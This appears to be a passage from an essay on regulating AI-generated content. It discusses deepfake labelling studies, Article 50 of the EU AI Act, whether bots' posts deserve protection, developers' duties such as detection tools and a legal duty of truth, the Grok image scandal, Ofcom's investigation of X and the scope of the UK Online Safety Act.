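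The experiments may exaggerate the effect. The official was a fictional character, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge. A voter who hears a fake recording of a real politician has other evidence. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a labelled recording is harmless. Fisher and colleagues mention that psychological effects may linger, and their test can account for them. If a labelled fake still misleads half its audience, a rule based on how likely a post is to mislead may require its removal.

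The rows for real footage show that a mistaken label can lead people to discount it. In the second experiment, calling a genuine confession a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%, so a politician caught on camera could benefit from a false warning. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite studies in which labels made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. This is a serious drawback because platforms labelled only a third of the deepfakes in the audit.

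### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

EU law has nevertheless made labelling compulsory in many cases. Article 50 of the AI Act places duties on providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Providers must design their systems to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI.
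- Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must tell people when they are seeing or hearing a deepfake.
- Deployers must disclose AI-generated content on matters of public interest if it has had no human review or editorial control.
- Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems.

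These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so all the duties now apply. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that nobody has to label content made before 2 August. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

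Article 50 is an AI-specific rule, but Fisher and colleagues could welcome it because it concerns disclosure and does not require platforms to remove anything. It also has a large gap, because the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could cover a large share of social media users. Someone who posts a deepfake of a politician they made for fun may have no legal duty to label it. Marks added by the provider are often easy to remove, and platforms themselves commonly strip them from uploads.

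### Does scale justify separate rules?

The argument from indistinguishable posts does not rule out separate rules based on scale. Forging a convincing video used to take skill and time, which limited the number of fakes even without moderation. Generative AI has removed that limit, and rules that worked when fakes were rare may fail when anyone can make hundreds in an afternoon.

Fisher and colleagues reply that platforms should put more effort into enforcing their existing rules. This is right if the only problem is a larger number of harmful posts. But moderators already struggle to keep up, as with the Haifa video that nobody at Meta reviewed. A platform that cannot review everything may need to reduce the volume, though it could do this without singling out AI content, for instance by limiting how often any account may post.

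A reviewer of the paper worried that large numbers of synthetic posts might distort people's view of reality even if each one is harmless. Rules about individual posts could not prevent this. Howard, Fisher and Kira agree that it could happen, but say that human content can have the same effect. Someone who sees only videos of university students protesting angrily will get a distorted picture of students, even if every video is genuine. Platforms therefore plausibly have a duty to choose responsibly what they show people, and this duty covers all content.

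The reply is right about the remedy, since the problem lies in what the platform promotes. But AI videos, unlike genuine footage, can show any number of protests that never took place. To correct a distorted feed, a platform may need to know how much of it is synthetic, even if it removes nothing for being synthetic. Some platforms already seem to use this information. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of EU moderation reports that found platforms acted against content tagged as synthetic largely by restricting its visibility.

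Branda (2025), in *Generated Intelligence*, extends the paper by asking how language models change people's judgement, identity and sense of responsibility, particularly in health care. Branda intends the commentary to "complement and deepen" the case for neutral rules.

### Evidence from elections

The researcher Sam Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee that he and his colleagues had found just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation, including deepfakes, in the whole 2024 general election campaign. In a poll, about 6% of voters could recall seeing a specific political deepfake. Many people had expected the flood of AI-generated content to do the most damage in elections.

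Before the May 2026 elections, experts and politicians told PoliticsHome that they now feared a mass of synthetic content more than a single viral fake. Counting viral cases would not detect that kind of harm.

The think tank Demos and the pollster Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults between 30 April and 6 May 2026 about political deepfakes and the use of chatbots for election information. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) describes growing public concern about misinformation and trust in online content. A poll like this is better evidence about trust than about exposure to deepfakes, because people who were fooled by a deepfake will not report having seen one, and others may mistake a genuine clip for a fake.

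Older methods of misleading voters are also still in use. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found AI videos in the 2026 campaign, but its biggest investigation concerned misleading bar charts in local election leaflets. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports more than a dozen leaflets with misleading, unsourced or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote. A rule written only for AI content would not cover one of those charts if a party posted it on Facebook.

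## Bots and AI developers: who has duties when no person is speaking

A party that posts a misleading bar chart has breached a duty, so a platform can remove the chart without violating the party's rights. A bot account, which posts automatically without continual human involvement, could post the same chart. Fisher and colleagues find bots philosophically trickier because their justification for removing a speaker's post is that the speaker breached a duty, and a bot is not a moral agent. It can do damage, as a shark or a hurricane can, but it cannot breach a duty.

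### Removing a bot's posts

It is tempting to say that a bot's output isn't speech at all, since nobody means anything by it. Someone set up the account, but if that person takes no further part, it is hard to see each post as something they chose to say. Howard, Fisher and Kira agree that bots have no free speech rights. They don't conclude that the posts are worthless. People can understand a bot's posts, which is why the posts can spread falsehoods and hateful stereotypes, and for the same reason they can also inform people. The argument then goes as follows:

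1. People can have an interest in seeing what a bot posts, for instance because they learn from it. This is a reason to leave the post up.
2. The bot has no interest in expressing itself, so by removing its post a platform could infringe only the audience's rights.
3. The platform should therefore weigh the audience's interest in seeing a harmful post against the interests of the people it would harm. With no speaker's interest to add, restriction is easier to justify than it would be for an identical post by a person.
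4. People who create bot accounts have a duty to monitor them and make sure they follow justified platform rules. In many cases, removing a bot's post enforces this duty.

An intimate deepfake posted by a bot is an easy case for moderation. The audience learns almost nothing from it, and the bot cannot be sharing it to condemn it, as a person might with a hateful image.

The last step covers only "many cases". If an owner tests a bot carefully and checks it every day, but it posts a dangerous falsehood anyway, the owner may have breached no duty. The platform can still remove the post, because the authors required a breach only to make removal compatible with the speaker's rights, and here no speaker has rights at stake. The owner's duty matters more when the platform wants to penalise the owner, for example by suspending their other accounts.

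Bots are harder to deal with when their owners have something to say. A charity might write fifty messages about flood safety and have a script post one every morning. It has the same interest in being heard as if an employee had posted them. Someone who tells a language model to argue about politics with strangers, and never looks at the account again, has a much weaker claim to protection. How much protection a post deserves therefore depends on how far the owner controls what the account says.

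### Is this still technology-neutral?

On this account, the same words can get less protection when a bot posts them than when a person does. Protection depends on who is speaking rather than on how the words were made, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's sentences keeps a speaker's full protection, and a stricter rule for bots applies even to sentences that a human wrote. Such a rule is therefore not specific to AI, although it resembles the kind of discrimination that Fisher and colleagues object to.

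It does create a problem for the argument from identical posts, whose premise is that moderators care only about how people interpret a post and what effects it has. If a person and a bot both post the rock advice, and nobody can tell which account is which, the effects will be the same. Yet in the authors' view, the platform has less reason to leave the bot's post up. The argument therefore works only when a person is behind both posts.

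A platform does not need separate rules for bots. Howard, Fisher and Kira say that restricting bots is easier to justify than restricting people, which allows stricter treatment without requiring it. A platform could apply its standard for people to every account. It would leave up some bot posts that it could rightly remove, but moderators would not have to establish that an account was a bot before acting. That is an advantage because, as Howard, Fisher and Kira point out, it may be hard to find out how a post was produced.

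### Whether to ban bot accounts

If bots have no rights, a platform could ban them. When the paper appeared, X was "seemingly rife with bot accounts", while Meta restricted bots other than its own bot characters. Fisher and colleagues think both approaches are reasonable. People may want to see what bots post, provided they know the accounts are bots. But the authors give more weight to people's interest in dealing with other human beings, which a platform swamped by bots would undermine.

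People's weightier interest is in not being swamped by bots, and a platform could protect it without a ban by demoting bots so that they take up less of people's feeds. Howard, Fisher and Kira compare the choice to the debate over anonymous accounts, where the costs and benefits may be finely balanced and platforms need not all adopt the same policy. They are much firmer about deception, arguing that even a platform that welcomes bots can aggressively remove any that are not labelled as bots, generate fake engagement, troll public figures or serve foreign interference operations.

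Howard, Fisher and Kira don't discuss bot bans further because such a ban is a rule about who may hold an account, and a bot's posts might not break any content rule.

### What developers owe

Fisher and colleagues discuss developers in only a few sentences. They argue that those who build the technology behind bots must install appropriate guardrails and improve the training data. They mention existing efforts, such as OpenAI's instruction to users not to mislead others and the block on depicting real people in its image generator, DALL-E. They add that such measures may never be complete, because language models generate text partly by chance and can invent new falsehoods, so platforms are still responsible too.

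This explains why developers' duties are not enough, but not how demanding they are. Howard's account of complicity could help answer that, since a developer that ignores known misuse of its model looks much like the garage owner who refuses to install lights.

Howard had also co-written a policy report that directly addressed the production of synthetic content. *Synthetic Politics* (2024), written with Kiran Basavaraj and Hannah Perry and published by the think tank Demos in partnership with UCL, sets out two action plans for public and private decision-makers. The first calls for urgent steps to reduce the production and spread of harmful synthetic content, and to help users so that it does them less harm. The second is a longer-term plan for using generative AI to support truth, equality and non-violence, for instance by helping more people take part in democracy.

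### Detection tools as a condition of release

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) make a more specific proposal in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. Anyone developing a foundation model (a general-purpose generative model) for public use would have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting its output before releasing it. The public could then use the tool for free, uploading a text or image to learn how likely it was that the model had produced all or part of it.

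Their case for putting this duty on developers is partly technical. As models improve, their output becomes harder to recognise just by examining it. Reliable detection then requires changes to the generator, which only its developer can make. The developer could build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can find. It could also keep a private log of everything the model produces and search it for matches, as a plagiarism checker does. The log seems harder to defeat by paraphrasing than a watermark, but it would also record what people had asked the model to make, which would reduce their privacy.

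Knott and colleagues want the law to require a tool that is reliable against current evasion techniques, though not perfect, and to let those who interpret the law decide what error rates are acceptable. They would regulate the relatively few companies that build foundation models, not the many that build products on top of them. Enforcement would be hardest for open-source models, because modified copies spread easily.

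Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires providers to mark their output, but it does not require them to have a proven detector before release. The proposal also fits well with technology-neutral rules. In a 2024 follow-up that Fisher and colleagues cite, Knott and his co-authors argue that platforms should have to use these detectors, and that a synthetic post that breaks no other rule should be flagged but left up.

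### A legal duty of truth

Detection does not address errors in the output itself. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) warn about careless speech, their term for plausible, confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They think such answers are more dangerous than obvious inventions like the rock advice, because even experts may miss the flaws and the damage to shared knowledge builds up over time.

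Content moderation is badly suited to this problem. Each post may do too little harm to justify removing it, and a person who repeats a chatbot's slightly wrong answer in good faith may have breached no duty. The fault, if there is any, probably lies with the company that designed the model to sound more certain than it should.

Wachter and colleagues found few legal duties to tell the truth in EU law, and those they found mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions. In the most promising precedent, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty on providers of general-purpose language models to minimise careless speech, by bringing their models' output closer to the truth and drawing on more varied and representative sources.

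The difficulty is deciding what counts as the truth. Wachter and colleagues themselves complain that developers treat truth as agreement with the training data, and they want open, democratic processes to guide the work instead. That may be reasonable for contested questions, but a vote does not make a factual claim true, and a government could abuse the power to define truthfulness.

### The users' right to information

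Rules for developers can also affect the people who use their products. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, July 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines two laws. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for example by giving detailed instructions for building weapons. The other bans chatbots unless their developers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and present diverse views on controversial issues.

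Brown doubts that chatbots have moral rights. He thinks developers might have a claim, since the US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that platforms make expressive choices when they moderate content, and training a model to refuse certain requests seems at least as expressive. But it is debatable whether users understand a refusal as a company speaking to them. Users have the clearest claim. Neither law restricts what they can ask a chatbot, but freedom of expression also includes a right to seek and receive information, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

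Both laws violate this right if it requires governments to leave the supply of information alone, but the right may support them if it requires governments to help citizens become well informed. Brown does not choose between these readings, and he accepts that safety might justify a restriction even if it infringes the right.

His argument does little to undermine Knott and colleagues' proposal, which gives people more information and stops no one from generating anything. The argument is more relevant to the duty of truth. A law against careless errors would serve people's interest in being well informed, but a cautious company might comply by refusing to discuss difficult subjects, leaving its users less informed. Fisher and colleagues appeal to the same audience interest when they defend bots' posts.

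### Grok

Fisher and colleagues treat the developer and the platform as separate companies. This division is harder to apply to the Grok scandal. The AI company xAI built the chatbot Grok, and X ran a version of it inside its social network. X was a subsidiary of xAI at the time, according to CryptoRank's *UK regulator probes X over Grok AI's harmful images*.

Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs in late 2025. Grok produced realistic sexualised images of women and children, and large numbers of them spread on X. In early January 2026, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot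 images* notes that X also limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers.

X was right that the users had done wrong, but their wrongdoing does not excuse the company. When the Grok account posts an image, the bot has no duties. Whoever runs the account has the duty to monitor it, and here that was the platform's own side. X could not present removal merely as enforcing its rules against somebody else, because it had helped to make the images available.

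The scandal also shows how much a developer can do. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, observes that other chatbot providers appear to have largely avoided this problem by using guardrails. Guardrails can stop a great deal, even though Fisher and colleagues are right that they cannot stop everything. X's rule on intimate images already covered fakes, so a special rule for AI images would have added little. The company needed to enforce its existing rule and stop its own product from making the images.

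### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026. A week later, it opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of these images, limit their spread and take them down quickly. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering their use of personal data and Grok's safeguards.

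Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom then announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its own control. In its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach age-restricted pornography. This fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. The investigation remained open, and Ofcom had not found that X had broken the law. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

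### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act mainly regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that offers none of these functions falls outside the Act. The table shows how the Act's duties on illegal content apply to chatbots and bots.

| Situation | Do the duties on illegal content apply? |
|---|---|
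| A user shares an AI-generated image with other users | Yes, as for any other image |
| A user's bot posts on a social network | Yes in principle, but it may be hard to show that the content is illegal |
| A platform's own chatbot posts on the platform | Uncertain, because the content may not count as user-generated |
| A user privately asks a standalone chatbot for an image, with no web search or sharing | No, though pornographic images require age checks |

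The Act takes the same approach as Fisher and colleagues to content that users share. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Act treats AI-generated fraud the same as human-made fraud. The Act also counts a post as a user's own when it comes from an automated tool they used.

In analysing bots, the firm faces the same puzzle as the philosophers. Many crimes require a mental element, such as intent. Under the Act, a bot's output can amount to an offence, but the Act does not specify whose state of mind counts. Winston Taylor suggest that it is easier to attribute intent when a bot follows fixed rules than when an unpredictable AI model writes its posts. If nobody had the required intent, the content may not be illegal, in which case the Act does not require the platform to remove it. A platform might therefore have to take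 down a person's post but not an identical one from a bot, whereas Fisher and colleagues think the bot's post deserves less protection.

Platforms must act on user-generated content, but Winston Taylor doubt that posts from an account the provider controls count as such. X's duties over posts by its chatbot Grok might then depend on whether the law treats Grok as a tool used by the person who prompted it.

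### New offences and powers

Parliament has closed some of these gaps with criminal law. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains. This makes the person who prompts the model responsible. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also makes it a crime to make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Platforms face a new duty to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and prevent re-uploads, as MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against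 the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a broader offence of developing or supplying chatbots that produce certain content, such as material promoting terrorism, or material encouraging self-harm when the user is under 18. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the government preferred to regulate AI services through the Online Safety Act. Lawyers' accounts of the outcome differ. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new chatbot offence, while Winston Taylor describes only a power to make regulations.

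That power lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, including by putting duties on AI services. The minister must report on progress by 31 December 2026. In October, *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services. So the general duty on standalone chatbots that the government promised in February was not yet in place.

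Extending the Act may not be simple. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks chatbots would probably need tailored rules. Rei-Anderson points out that the existing duties concern how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, while a chatbot can do harm in a conversation that nobody else sees. A site that hosts thousands of downloadable models might struggle to assess the risks of each one. Requiring companies to look for illegal material in private chats could also compromise users' privacy in a way that moderating public posts does not.
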